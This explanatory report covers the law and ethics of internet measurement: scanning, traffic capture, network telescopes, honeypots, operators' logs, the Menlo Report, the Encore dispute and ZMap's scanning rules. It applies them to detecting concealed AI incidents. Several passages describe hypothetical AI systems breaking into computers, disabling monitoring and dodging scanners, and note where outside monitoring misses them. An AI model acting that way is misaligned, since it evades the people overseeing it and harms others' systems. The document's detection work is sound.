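# Legal and ethical limits on internet measurement and traffic monitoring

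## How do outsiders observe the internet, and what could they see of a hidden AI incident?

Internet measurement uses experiments and observation to study questions such as which computers answer on the internet, how traffic travels between them, and who attacks whom. Universities, security companies, civil-society groups and hobbyists all do it, usually without official powers and often without the knowledge of the people whose machines they measure. *Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, 2026), a draft guide for the Internet Research Task Force, divides the field into active and passive measurement. Active measurement generates or modifies traffic, as when a researcher sends a test message to a server and records the reply. Passive measurement means observing traffic that other people send anyway.

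Several bodies of law and custom restrict internet measurement and traffic monitoring. Probing a stranger's computer may violate laws against hacking, and recording a stranger's messages may violate laws against wiretapping. Data protection law can cover a list of internet addresses, no matter how its holder obtained it. These limits apply to ordinary research and also to the newer problem of detecting concealed AI incidents, in which an AI system does something harmful or unauthorised that its developer, its operator or a government knows about but does not disclose. An independent observer, meaning a person or group that measures the internet without state powers or the cooperation of those being observed, might still notice traces of such an incident.

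### Packets, addresses and what encryption leaves visible

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, blocks of at most about 1,500 bytes on most networks. Each packet has a header, which holds the information the network needs to deliver it, and a payload, which is the content being sent, such as a piece of a web page, an email, or part of a file. The header includes two IP addresses, one for each end of the exchange, and usually two port numbers, which direct the packet to a particular program on a machine. Encrypted web traffic conventionally goes to port 443. IPv4, the older address system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses with some 65,000 ports each. Its successor, IPv6, allows too many addresses for anyone to try them all.

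Network operators seldom keep whole packets. Their routers summarise them in flow records, which are similar to an itemised phone bill. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) sets the standard format for these records. A flow is a set of packets that pass one point in the network during some interval and share certain properties, traditionally the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. The record lists these properties along with measurements such as the total number of bytes.

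Encryption scrambles a packet's payload so that only the two ends can read it. The IP addresses stay visible because the network needs them to deliver the packet. The website's name is usually visible too. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* describes that name as perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted by TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. The standard it sets out hides the name when both ends support it. The browser encrypts its real opening message with a key that the hosting provider publishes, then wraps it in an outer message with innocuous values. An observer can see which provider the browser contacted but not which of the provider's sites. The DNS query that looks up the site's IP address can still reveal the site unless the user encrypts that as well.

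Packet sizes and timing also remain visible, and they can reveal some of the content of encrypted messages. Chatbots send their answers a word fragment at a time. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used the lengths of those fragments to reconstruct 27% of encrypted responses and infer the topic of 53%. Wiretap law relies heavily on the distinction between content (the substance of a communication) and traffic data (everything else about it, such as addresses, times and volumes, which US law calls non-content), but technically the two are not sharply separated.

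### Scanning

A scanner sends a packet requesting a connection to an address and port, and records whether anything answers. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the large commercial service of that name does this in two steps. The service first looks for ports that respond. It then completes the opening exchange of the protocol running there and stores the reply, from which it derives details such as the software version and the device's maker. It sends about 26.5 million probes a second, enough to reach every public IPv4 address roughly once every two and a half minutes, and lists 794 million services. The owners of the machines it probes never agreed to take part. However, the service sees only its own probes and the answers to them, not other people's communications, and the company does not exploit vulnerabilities or bypass logins.

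An AI system acting without authorisation could show up in scan data if it set up a server, such as a relay or a file store on a rented machine. The server could expose the same kind of evidence that security teams already search for in Censys. They look for known attack software or reused cryptographic keys to find the machines from which attackers direct break-ins, and they sometimes find these machines before the attackers use them.

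A scanner such as Censys would find a machine used by an AI system only if the machine stayed online for a while. When Durumeric and colleagues put 100 new test machines online, Censys took 12.3 hours on average to find them. They estimate that it sees 98% of services on the ten most common ports but only 62% across all ports, and a full sweep of every port takes nine months. Censys would probably miss a server that ran for an hour on an unusual port. Even when it detects a program on a machine, the scan doesn't show whether a person or an AI system installed it.

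### Capture at a network link

To monitor traffic passively, an observer must capture it along its path, for example by tapping a cable or copying what passes through a router. The network operator owns the equipment, so the observer needs the operator's permission. The communications belong to everyone whose traffic crosses that link, and almost none of these people will know about the recording.

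Outside researchers get little traffic data. CAIDA, an internet research centre at the University of California San Diego, records traffic on a link between two American cities. According to Mok, Jones and colleagues in *Data and analysis on CAIDA's 100G packet traces*, the traces cover one hour a month and contain only packet headers, with the IP addresses scrambled. The scrambling stopped the team from joining the traces to other data. Researchers must also accept the terms of use in CAIDA's *Anonymized Two-Way Traffic Packet Header Traces*. An incident that lasted one afternoon would most likely fall outside the recorded hour. Even if it didn't, nobody could tell from the trace whose machines took part.

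An observer with a better vantage point could learn more. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on the encrypted traffic between users and 50 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Using only the timing and volume of the traffic, the classifier identified the agent in use with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false identifications.

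Recognising misbehaviour is harder than recognising a product. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 agent sessions, some of them cyberattacks in a sealed environment, and tried 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on them. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious sessions from benign ones, but the test set had 189 benign sessions and 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled everything benign would also have scored 90%. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious sessions. One of the better ones caught 17 of the 20, with two false alarms. If one session in ten thousand on a busy link were malicious, those error rates would produce over a hundred false alarms for every malicious session caught.

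### Honeypots and network telescopes

Some observers record only the traffic that reaches their own equipment, without probing anyone else's. A network telescope records whatever arrives at a block of unused addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so every packet is a scan, an attack, a mistake or some other anomaly, as Merit Network's *ORION Network Telescope Research Data Catalog* (2026) says of its own 475,000 addresses. Other telescopes use borrowed addresses. CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* describes one that uses addresses belonging to Amateur Radio Digital Communications and offers its data to vetted researchers.

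If an AI system scanned the internet by sending *N* probes to random IPv4 addresses, a telescope with *n* addresses should receive about *N* × *n* / 2³² of them. The San Diego telescope covers roughly one address in 400, so it would receive about 25 of 10,000 random probes. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller telescope, built from 336 rented cloud machines for about $1,421, that would most likely receive none of the 10,000.

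The formula assumes random targets, but attackers increasingly choose specific ones. Kempen and colleagues compared their cloud telescope with the San Diego telescope and a Dutch one over the same weeks in 2025. Of the 941,000 scanners they identified, only 0.6% appeared in all three. An AI system that targeted a single company would not appear in data from any of the three. The San Diego telescope has also shrunk to about 64% of its original size, because IPv4 addresses are scarce and their owners want them for other uses.

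A honeypot is a computer that its owner exposes to attack to study the attackers. Unlike a network telescope, it responds to visitors, so it records much more, including their requests, the passwords they try and the commands they run. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes honeypots built for AI attackers. Their fake services withhold something an attacker wants, such as login credentials, until the visitor writes a short text, for example a record explaining a software change. Models write such texts differently. Using these differences and the names that agents gave for themselves, the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

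This is probably the most direct evidence of AI involvement that outsiders can collect on their own equipment, but it has two gaps that matter for a concealed incident. The method compares an attacker with traces from known models, which would not include a developer's unreleased model. It also identifies the model but not who is running it.

The owner of an ordinary honeypot touches only their own machine and sees only messages addressed to it. Some designs also act on the attacker's computer. Pasquini and colleagues mention one that plants booby-trapped files to run code there, and they set such methods aside as a form of hacking back.

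### Public records and operators' logs

Many websites publish a record of their own use, such as a wiki's edit history or a software project's list of changes. An observer can load these public pages like any other visitor and read what people or programs posted, which may include details about bystanders. If an AI system used a public site to store notes or pass messages, an observer could read the text itself. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* recovered about 18,000 posts by AI agents from one German wiki's edit history, including posts from deleted pages, but none of the agents' internal reasoning, which only OpenAI holds.

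Website operators have more information than they publish. A typical web server logs every request with the visitor's address, the time, the page and the browser's description of itself. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes six AI web agents using similar evidence: the spacing of their requests, signals in the network protocols and behaviour inside the browser. Claude's requests came quickly and evenly, while ChatGPT's varied most in their spacing and included long idle periods. A log could also show failed break-ins and pages fetched faster than a person could fetch them, neither of which would appear in an edit history.

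Outsiders who work from logs do not touch any equipment, because the operator has already done the recording. The logs cover communications by the site's visitors, most of whom have nothing to do with any incident. In *Network Monitoring & Measurement*, a talk to European network operators, Cormack (2005) classed log files as a product of passive monitoring and warned that they can also contain content, such as email subject lines. Some operators analyse their own records and publish the results, as the Wikimedia Foundation did for edits by OpenAI agents, according to Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

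### Inside a company's own network

All of these sources depend on something leaving the place where the AI system runs. If an AI system copies files between its developer's own servers, tampers with code there or switches off a monitoring program, the packets stay on cables that no outsider can tap. The servers typically sit behind a gateway that outside scans do not get past, and telescopes and honeypots receive nothing. Insiders can miss activity too. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that software on employees' computers cannot observe agents that run entirely in the cloud.

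Traffic that leaves an organization's network often carries the address of a cloud provider or a shared gateway, so an outside observer can identify the provider but not the customer. Outside measurement is therefore useful for incidents in which an AI system reaches other people's machines, but almost useless for incidents that stay within the organization's own systems.

### Four kinds of limit

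Researchers fear criminal law more than any other limit, because the state can prosecute and imprison them. The relevant offences are mainly accessing computers without permission and intercepting other people's communications.

Under civil law, people who suffer harm can sue even if no crime was committed. Durumeric and colleagues report that one of their probes triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, even though it followed the protocol's rules. They stopped, worked with Juniper on a patch and resumed slowly. If a network had gone down, its owner might have considered suing.

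Data protection law governs information about identifiable people, and regulators enforce it. It covers storing and sharing data as well as collecting it, so a honeypot owner who collected a log legally can still have duties over how long to keep it and whom to show it to.

Review boards, conferences and colleagues enforce professional ethics, and the penalty is a rejected paper or a damaged reputation. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 researchers in one European group and found that they relied on mentors and colleagues more than on formal guidelines. The sample is small, but the researchers' complaint that requirements differ between institutions, countries and conferences is easy to believe.

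Internet measurement can also be legal but unethical. Censys states that its data collection complies with US law and with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, but critics have called it unethical for collecting more about a service than its presence. Secretly recording a neighbour's messages, by contrast, would breach every limit at once. Which limits apply depends mostly on whose equipment the observer touches, whose communications they see and what they keep.

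| Source | Equipment touched | Communications seen | Limits it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Strangers' computers | The observer's own probes and the replies | Criminal law on computer misuse; civil claims for disruption; ethics of burden and opt-outs |
| Capture at a link | The network operator's | Those of everyone using the link | Criminal and civil wiretap law; data protection; ethics of consent |
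| Network telescope | The observer's or a host's | Unsolicited packets to unused addresses | Data protection for the senders' addresses; ethics of sharing data |
| Honeypot | The observer's, unless it hacks back | Visitors' exchanges with the honeypot | Data protection; civil claims if intruders use it against others; criminal law if it hacks back |
| Public records | A website open to all | Published material | Data protection; civil claims over terms of use; ethics of exposing bystanders |
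| Operators' logs | None | Those of the operator's users | Legal limits on disclosure; data protection; civil claims for breach of confidence |

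## What do research ethics norms ask of people who measure other people's networks?

Researchers who measure the internet took most of their ethical rules from medicine. In 1979, after a long history of abuses in medical and behavioural research, a US national commission issued the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for protecting the people scientists study: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The US government later based a regulation on these principles. Under this regulation, called the Common Rule, review boards oversee federally funded research on human subjects. Network researchers mostly worked outside this system because they thought they were studying machines.

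*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) examines how the report came about, using interviews with 11 of the 15 people the report lists as participants. The work began in 2009 with workshops attached to meetings of PREDICT, a US Department of Homeland Security programme that helped researchers share records of real network traffic. Most participants were volunteers, and most were academics in network measurement and security, though a few were lawyers and officials. They wanted to make data sharing easier and settle old controversies. They also decided to treat much network data as data about human subjects, which went against the usual practice in their field.

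The guidance has no enforcement mechanism. Dittrich and Kenneally address it to independent researchers as well as to universities and companies, so its intended audience includes a group of volunteers recording packets.

### The four principles

Review boards traditionally ask whether a study has human subjects, but the Menlo Report's test is whether the study could harm humans. Someone who probes a hospital's network could hurt a patient by crashing a device, even without learning anything about the patient. Researchers should therefore begin by listing everyone the study might affect, including network owners, ordinary users, victims of crime, and criminals who might exploit the results.

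Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily, after the researcher has explained the risks in language they understand, and can withdraw without penalty. Consent to one study does not cover another, and one member of an organisation cannot consent for the rest. Dittrich and Kenneally extend the principle to people who are not the target of a study but feel its effects. These include the owner of every machine that a scan probes and everyone who used a link on the day its traffic was recorded.

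Beneficence mostly means weighing harms against benefits. Researchers have to work out who could suffer, reduce the risk where they can, and prepare for accidents, for instance by listing people to contact if a probe breaks something. Only benefits to society count, so a researcher can't justify a risk to strangers with the value of a publication. Records that identify people need protection for as long as they exist, and researchers should destroy them once the project and a reasonable retention period are over.

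Under the principle of justice, researchers should not select a population for its religion, nationality or politics when these are irrelevant to the research question, or because it is convenient to study. The second condition is awkward for passive monitoring, since researchers record traffic wherever an operator lets them.

Dittrich and Kenneally added respect for law and public interest as a fourth principle because many laws bear on network research and often conflict across borders. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, explain what they are doing and why, and document their methods so that others can hold them to account. If a law conflicts with another law or with the public interest, they need an ethically defensible justification and must accept responsibility for the consequences.

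Because these principles are abstract, a companion report, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Bailey and Kenneally, 2013), applies them to real and invented cases. According to Finn and Shilton, it contains 20 case studies of controversial network and security research, along with questions researchers can ask about their own projects. In one case from the Menlo Report itself, a researcher runs live malware to watch how criminals control it, and despite several layers of protection it might escape and infect other people's computers. Dittrich and Kenneally do not forbid the study, but they would have a review board compare the added risk with the infections and crashes that users already face every day, and then with the value of understanding the malware.

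The network researchers Partridge and Allman made a much smaller proposal in *Addressing Ethical Considerations in Network Measurement Papers* (2015), which they followed with a journal version in 2016. They proposed that every measurement paper address whether collecting the data could cause tangible harm to anyone, and whether the data could reveal private information about individuals with current techniques. If either is possible, the researchers should describe their precautions. Partridge and Allman argue that recording traffic causes no tangible harm in itself, but that disclosing the recording can cause serious harm. The danger can also grow as new techniques appear. In 2001 researchers showed that the time between encrypted packets gives clues to the passwords people type, and Partridge and Allman point out that this method would probably work on recordings published in the 1980s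 and early 1990s. Unlike the Menlo group, they treat legality as separate from ethics.

### Doing without consent

Nobody can ask millions of people for permission to record a busy link. Under the Common Rule, which the Menlo Report adopts on this point, a review board can waive consent if a study meets four conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations.
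2. The waiver does not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
3. The researcher could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
4. The researcher gives subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Urgency is not one of the conditions for waiving consent. Dittrich and Kenneally give two examples of studies where consent is impracticable: modelling the traffic on a backbone link, and studying a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled by one criminal) that runs on hundreds of thousands of home machines. Boards often ask the researcher to notify people later and delete their data on request, but they may waive that too in research on crime. They grant waivers more readily for existing data than for new collection. A researcher with a waiver can still break the law if a wiretap statute requires consent.

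Learmonth's draft guide offers two substitutes for individual consent. With proxy consent, someone who knows the users' expectations, such as a network operator or employer, agrees on their behalf. An employer's terms of service might permit this for engineering work but not for academic research. With implied consent, the researcher presumes that people would agree. For example, the owner of a popular web server presumably expects surveys of which protocols it supports. The draft rules out implied consent for any experiment that may collect sensitive or identifying data, so researchers cannot rely on it for most recordings of other people's traffic. The draft is a working document that proposes no standard, so its authority is limited. The January 2026 version was due to expire on 29 July 2026 unless a newer one replaced it.

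### Review boards and conference committees

Institutional review boards at American universities decide whether a study has human subjects and, if so, whether it may go ahead. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or data through intervention or interaction. A board can easily conclude that a traffic study has no human subjects and exempt it.

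Pauley and McDaniel (2023) explain in *Understanding the Ethical Frameworks of Internet Measurement Studies* that this conclusion is often too hasty. Board members, who are rarely network experts, may not realise that a recording of hostile scans can also contain private traffic from misconfigured devices. They may trust a reversible anonymisation method. They may also overlook indirect harms. For example, a published list of scanning addresses could lead criminals to household devices that are already infected. One researcher told Amin and colleagues that the boards consist mostly of doctors, who ask whether anyone will die and approve the study if the answer is no.

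Conferences are the other gatekeepers, because computer scientists publish their most prestigious work there. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces how the four leading security conferences took on this role. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013. It set up a research ethics committee in 2022, as did the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. NDSS now has one too, while ACM CCS leaves the job to the chairs of its subject tracks. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it, question the authors and make a recommendation. The committee has no formal power to reject the paper, so the programme chairs make that decision.

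All of this happens after the researchers have collected their data, so refusing to publish a study won't help people it has already put in danger. The penalty also only works on people who want to publish at these conferences. Two researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed played down the worry that rejected authors will take their work elsewhere, because papers published elsewhere count for little in an academic career. That wouldn't matter to someone who wants a newspaper story.

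### The Encore dispute

In March 2014 Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, then at Georgia Tech, launched Encore, a system for measuring web censorship without volunteers in the censored countries. The owner of an ordinary website added a short piece of code to a page, which made each visitor's browser invisibly try to load material from a site that a government might block. The browser reported the result to the researchers, who inferred the visitor's country from the IP address. *No Encore for Encore?* (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015) reports that at least 17 volunteers installed the code, which produced measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, including more than 100 measurements each from Iran and Saudi Arabia.

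The visitors had not agreed to this. A censor's log could show their addresses requesting a banned site, and they would not have known why.

Burnett and Feamster had consulted their review board before the launch. According to Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, the board declined to review the project because it did not consider the work human-subjects research. Princeton's board reached the same view. Soon after the launch, Bendert Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, warned the team that they might be putting people at risk. The team responded by testing only Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers contact all the time because so many pages contain their buttons. The requests became much less conspicuous, but Encore could no longer detect the blocking of, say, an opposition party's website.

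SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the Encore paper in 2015 after a heated debate and printed a statement of ethical concerns at the top, which it had never done before. The conference's committee objected that Encore's requests, unlike those from advertising trackers, did not even notionally reflect what the user wanted. It also objected that people in countries without due process might be punished, and that most people living under censorship would probably have refused to take part.

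Burnett and Feamster replied that ordinary browsing already exposes people to hidden requests of this kind. They also argued that asking for consent would require explaining technical concepts in many languages and would shrink the study until it was no better than existing volunteer projects. Consent might also increase the danger, they said, because users who had agreed could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the request. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubted that deniability is worth much in a country without independent courts, and they warned of a race to the bottom if researchers adopt the advertising industry's standards. They found little information on how often governments punish people for trying to open a blocked page, so neither side could quantify the risk.

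Narayanan and Zevenbergen concluded that Encore had significant benefits, that its team could mitigate some of the potential harms, and that the team should have been more open with users. Neither was a detached judge, since Zevenbergen had raised the original complaint and Narayanan had supervised a thesis that used a similar method.

The committee's point about refusal seems the hardest to answer. Researchers who can't ask everyone may reasonably presume consent when they expect people to say yes. But Burnett and Feamster argued for skipping consent partly because they expected that asking would lose them most of their participants, although they attributed this to the difficulty of explaining the study.

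Encore also shows that law and ethics can diverge. Jonathan Mayer, an expert on US computer law, told Narayanan and Zevenbergen that Encore complied with US computer-abuse law, but no small team could have checked the laws of 170 countries. Burnett and Feamster (2014) left wider deployment to future ethical guidelines. They argued that even if those guidelines ruled it out, *Encore* would still have shown that attackers could endanger users by the same means.

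### What researchers do in practice

Pauley and McDaniel looked for the field's unwritten rules in ten measurement papers from the five years before 2023, all accepted by conferences that mentioned ethics in their calls for papers. Seven of the papers studied scanners, and the researchers assumed they could record a scanner without its operator's consent. Data from ordinary users was acceptable if it arrived by accident or if the researchers stored it securely. All ten papers anonymised something before publication, though some named vulnerable companies or domains. Since every paper had passed review, the sample can't show what reviewers would refuse.

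The interviews by Amin and colleagues show how easily careful researchers cause damage. One had scanned a million addresses that all led to a single misconfigured router, which stopped accepting connections. Another recalled a doctoral student whose first active measurement cut the whole institute off from the internet. A third had set up a vulnerable machine to study attackers, found that a botnet was routing real users' data through it, and discarded the data. The researchers disagreed about whether anyone can weigh such risks in advance. One thought the probabilities were unknowable, and another wanted somebody else to weigh them because researchers are biased towards their own topics.

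Formal requirements have grown since then, but it isn't clear that they have made researchers think harder. Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for ethics-related terms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Such terms were largely absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of the papers accepted in 2024. In 2025 USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly for leaving it out. More than half of the interviewees said that writing these sections helps them reflect, but two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers, and some authors had a language model write the section. One interviewee had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. The interviewees volunteered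 for a study of ethics, so they probably care more about it than their colleagues do, and practice across the field may be worse.

### Recording traffic to expose a cover-up

Suppose five volunteers suspect that an AI company's system is breaking into other organisations' computers and that the company is hiding it. An engineer at a regional internet provider offers to copy all the traffic on a link that carries connections for the company and 20,000 other customers. The group has no university affiliation or federal funding, so the Common Rule does not require it to consult a review board. But the group also has no board to grant a waiver or advise it against a bad plan.

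Respect for persons raises the problem of consent. Asking the company would warn it, and asking 20,000 customers isn't feasible. The provider might give proxy consent if its terms of service allow that, but a single engineer can't give it on the provider's behalf. The group could still check whether its plan meets the four conditions for waiving consent, which depends heavily on what data it records.

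| Condition | Every packet on the link | Flow records for the company's addresses only |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Fails: a leak could expose thousands of people's browsing and any unencrypted messages | Arguable: the records still show who contacted the company |
| No adverse effect on rights | Fails wherever customers have a legal right against interception | Depends on how the law treats traffic data |
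| Impracticable without a waiver | Met | Met |
| Information afterwards | Possible through the provider | Possible through the provider |

Beneficence, by contrast, gives the group a reason to record the traffic. If the suspicion is right, exposure could protect future victims, which is the kind of benefit to society that Dittrich and Kenneally want researchers to count. But the group has to discount that benefit by the chance that the suspicion is wrong and the chance that the recording proves nothing. The second chance is high because traffic classifiers raise so many false alarms. A mistaken accusation would harm the company's staff, and the recording would put the customers at risk either way. Learmonth advises researchers to assume that any data they collect may be disclosed, through a security mistake or because a state demands it.

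Singling out the company is compatible with justice because the reason for choosing it bears on the research question. Including the customers is harder to justify, since they would bear the risk only because their provider employs a sympathetic engineer.

The fourth principle conflicts with itself here. The group should be open about its methods, but if it announces the recording beforehand, the company can reroute its traffic. The group could resolve this by writing down the plan, the reasons and the deletion date in advance, giving them to a lawyer and an outside network expert, and publishing everything afterwards. The lawyer and the expert could also weigh the harms against the benefits, because the group is too invested to do that well.

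It is harder to say whether the public interest can outweigh respect for law. The Menlo Report leaves room for this, but the passage concerns laws that conflict with each other or "contravene the public interest". Narayanan and Zevenbergen read it as covering exceptional cases in which researchers can show that a law, or a type of law, is not in the public interest. A censorship law might qualify. A wiretap law is a much worse candidate, because it protects the 20,000 customers and the public has an interest in keeping it. The group would have to argue that a generally good law has a bad effect in this one case, and almost anyone who wants to tap a line could say the same. Even a convincing argument would give the group no defence in court, since the Menlo Report tells researchers to accept the consequences. It might not persuade their peers either, since the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues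 interviewed generally thought that conferences should reject even highly important results if they were obtained unethically.

Given these facts, the group should turn down the full recording. It can run honeypots, search public edit histories and ask suspected victims to check their own logs, none of which involves tapping anyone's line. If one of these methods turns up a date and an address, the group can ask the provider to examine a few hours of its existing records.

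## What are the accepted rules for scanning the whole internet, and are they followed?

Scanning the whole internet sends packets to millions of people who never asked for them, though it doesn't expose people's communications as recording a link's traffic does. Since 2013 researchers have had informal rules for scanning considerately, but following them could make a concealed AI incident harder to find.

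### How a fast scan works

Scanning the whole IPv4 internet used to take months or many machines. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent about three months on one scan with three servers. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free program that could check one port on every public address in under 45 minutes from a single computer on an office network.

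ZMap is fast largely because it stores so little data as it scans. Older scanners keep track of every address they have tried and wait for a reply. ZMap sends one packet to each address and moves on, while a separate part of the program collects the replies. It computes a code from each destination address and a secret key, and puts the code in packet fields that affect the reply. ZMap discards stray packets because they won't carry the right code.

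The program also visits the addresses in a scrambled order, since going through them numerically would hit each network with a sudden burst. Storing a shuffled list of four billion addresses would be slow, so ZMap treats addresses as numbers and gets each one from the last by multiplication:

next address = *g* × current address (mod *p*)

Here *p* is 2³² + 15, the smallest prime larger than the number of IPv4 addresses. ZMap chooses *g* so that the sequence passes through every number from 1 to *p* − 1 before it repeats. With *p* = 7 and *g* = 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then returns to 1. The scanner only has to store *g*, the first address and the current one. It skips reserved addresses and any whose owners have opted out.

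Each address receives one 40-byte packet. A network with 65,536 addresses, about what a large university might have, receives 65,536 packets in 2,700 seconds, or about 24 a second. The table compares this with a slower scan and with Censys, which scans continuously and covers many ports.

| Scan | One address | 256 addresses | 65,536 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One port in 45 minutes | One packet in all | One every 11 seconds | 24 a second |
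| One port in 12 hours | One packet in all | One every 3 minutes | 1.5 a second |
| Censys, continuously | One every 2.5 minutes | 1.7 a second | 437 a second |

Even 24 packets a second is only about a kilobyte per second, so the load is trivial. Operators notice the pattern of a stranger trying addresses all over their network, as an attacker looking for a weak machine would.

### The 2013 rules

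Since prior consent was impracticable and internet addresses have no equivalent of the file that websites use to turn search engines away, Durumeric and his co-authors concluded that the most they could do was limit the harm and let people leave. They recommended that anyone running such scans should:

1. coordinate with the administrators of their own network, who will have to handle inquiries;
2. check that the scan won't overwhelm that network or its provider;
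3. show that the scans are benign, using web pages and DNS entries for the scanning machines;
4. explain the purpose and scope of the scans in all communications;
5. offer a simple way to opt out, and act on requests promptly;
6. scan no more widely or often than the research needs;
7. spread the traffic over time or over several source addresses where feasible.

They took it for granted that scanners would not exploit vulnerabilities or get into protected systems, and would obey local law.

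The team ran about 200 scans in a year under these rules and heard from 145 recipients. Most warned of a possible infection or politely asked to be excluded. Fifteen were hostile, and in two cases the university received a retaliatory flood of traffic.

Some of the rules conflict. For its largest project, the team spread the scan over 12 hours and 64 source addresses, so a network of 65,536 addresses would receive a probe from any one source only about every 42 seconds. This sets off fewer false alarms but, as the team acknowledged, also makes the scan harder to spot for administrators who would want to know about it.

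*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) largely endorses the original rules. It adds that researchers should first check whether someone has already collected the data, and should test new probes on their own machines. It also warns against treating the list as a set of requirements or as proof that a study was ethical. Sometimes, it says, scanning without attribution may be better, and leaving out particular networks could invalidate the results. The example it gives is tracking a specific threat actor.

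### Putting a name on a probe

An operator who finds an unfamiliar address in a log can look up its DNS name or open it in a browser. Georgia Tech's *Opt-Out Page* is typical of what they might find. It states that the machine belongs to the university and scans the entire internet for research, lists the scans' source address ranges, and gives an email address for opting out.

Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, in *Attribution of Internet Probes*, proposed a common format for such notices. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in November 2023 as RFC 9511. The scanner's owner writes a short text file called probing.txt, with a contact, an expiry date and a one-line description of the measurement. An operator can find it in either of two ways:

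- **From the source address.** The operator looks up the name that belongs to the probe's address and fetches the file from a fixed location on that website. The probe itself doesn't change, but the method fails if the researcher doesn't control the address, as when volunteers' devices send the probes.
- **From the probe itself.** The packet carries a web address, email address or phone number. This works from any source, but it can distort the measurement because some networks discard packets with unexpected contents.

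RFC 9511 is informational, so nobody has to follow it. The contact information in a probe also doesn't prove who sent it. An attacker could put a university's email address in a packet, and the university would get the complaints. RFC 9511 therefore advises operators not to trust the information until they have confirmed it, which is easier to do when a scanner uses both methods.

Most operators cannot check a scanner's motives. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, keeps a public list of research scanners. In *Researchers Scanning the Internet*, Ullrich (2025) counted 36 groups and about 33,000 addresses on the list. He considers identification a minimum requirement, but he accepts scanners' stated purpose unless there is evidence of malice.

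### How many scanners comply

Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*, compared the rules with the traffic reaching a large network telescope. They identified 46 organisations that scan the internet. Nearly 70% of the scanners that seemed to be conducting surveys did not reveal who ran them. Of those that could be identified, about half offered no effective way to opt out. If both percentages count scanners in the same way, a network operator could opt out of only about 15% of these surveys.

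The 70% figure depends on guessing the purpose of scanners with unknown owners, some of whom may have been attackers preparing a break-in. The failures among identifiable scanners are harder to excuse, because those organisations had already accepted that they should identify themselves.

Only seven scanners checked that an opt-out request came from a legitimate administrator. Without that check, anyone can have someone else's network removed from a survey. For example, a person or AI system that had hijacked a company's server could ask the scanners not to scan it.

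Censys is among the more careful scanners. According to Durumeric and colleagues, it identifies its scanning machines unless there is a specific reason not to, such as tracking an attacker for a takedown operation. The company first answers opt-out requests with an explanation of the scans, because many operators then withdraw their request and many of the emails come from automated systems. It also checks requests against public ownership records, and exclusions expire after a year. Microsoft also scans the whole internet and asks for information to verify ownership, but its exclusions are permanent.

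Censys currently excludes 39 organisations, which hold 0.03% of the address space. Only four asked it to leave out a block of 65,536 addresses or more, and all four are universities (Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Indiana and KU Leuven), so an opt-out is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing.

### How much blocking and opt-outs hide

An operator can also block a scanner without telling anyone. Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman (2014), in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning*, measured how often this had happened to the University of Michigan, which had run 390 scans for encrypted websites in under two years. They scanned at the same time and in the same order from Michigan and from a part of Georgia Tech's network that had never been used for scanning. They then retried the machines that had answered only Georgia Tech, in case packets had been lost.

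At least 0.05% of public addresses had become unreachable from Michigan, which changed the count of encrypted websites by 0.4% to 0.6%. Another 208 organisations had requested exclusion, which removed a further 0.15% of addresses. More than half of the organisations that blocked Michigan did so only after more than a year of daily scans. Many of those who explained how they had noticed the scans had found odd entries in web or login logs.

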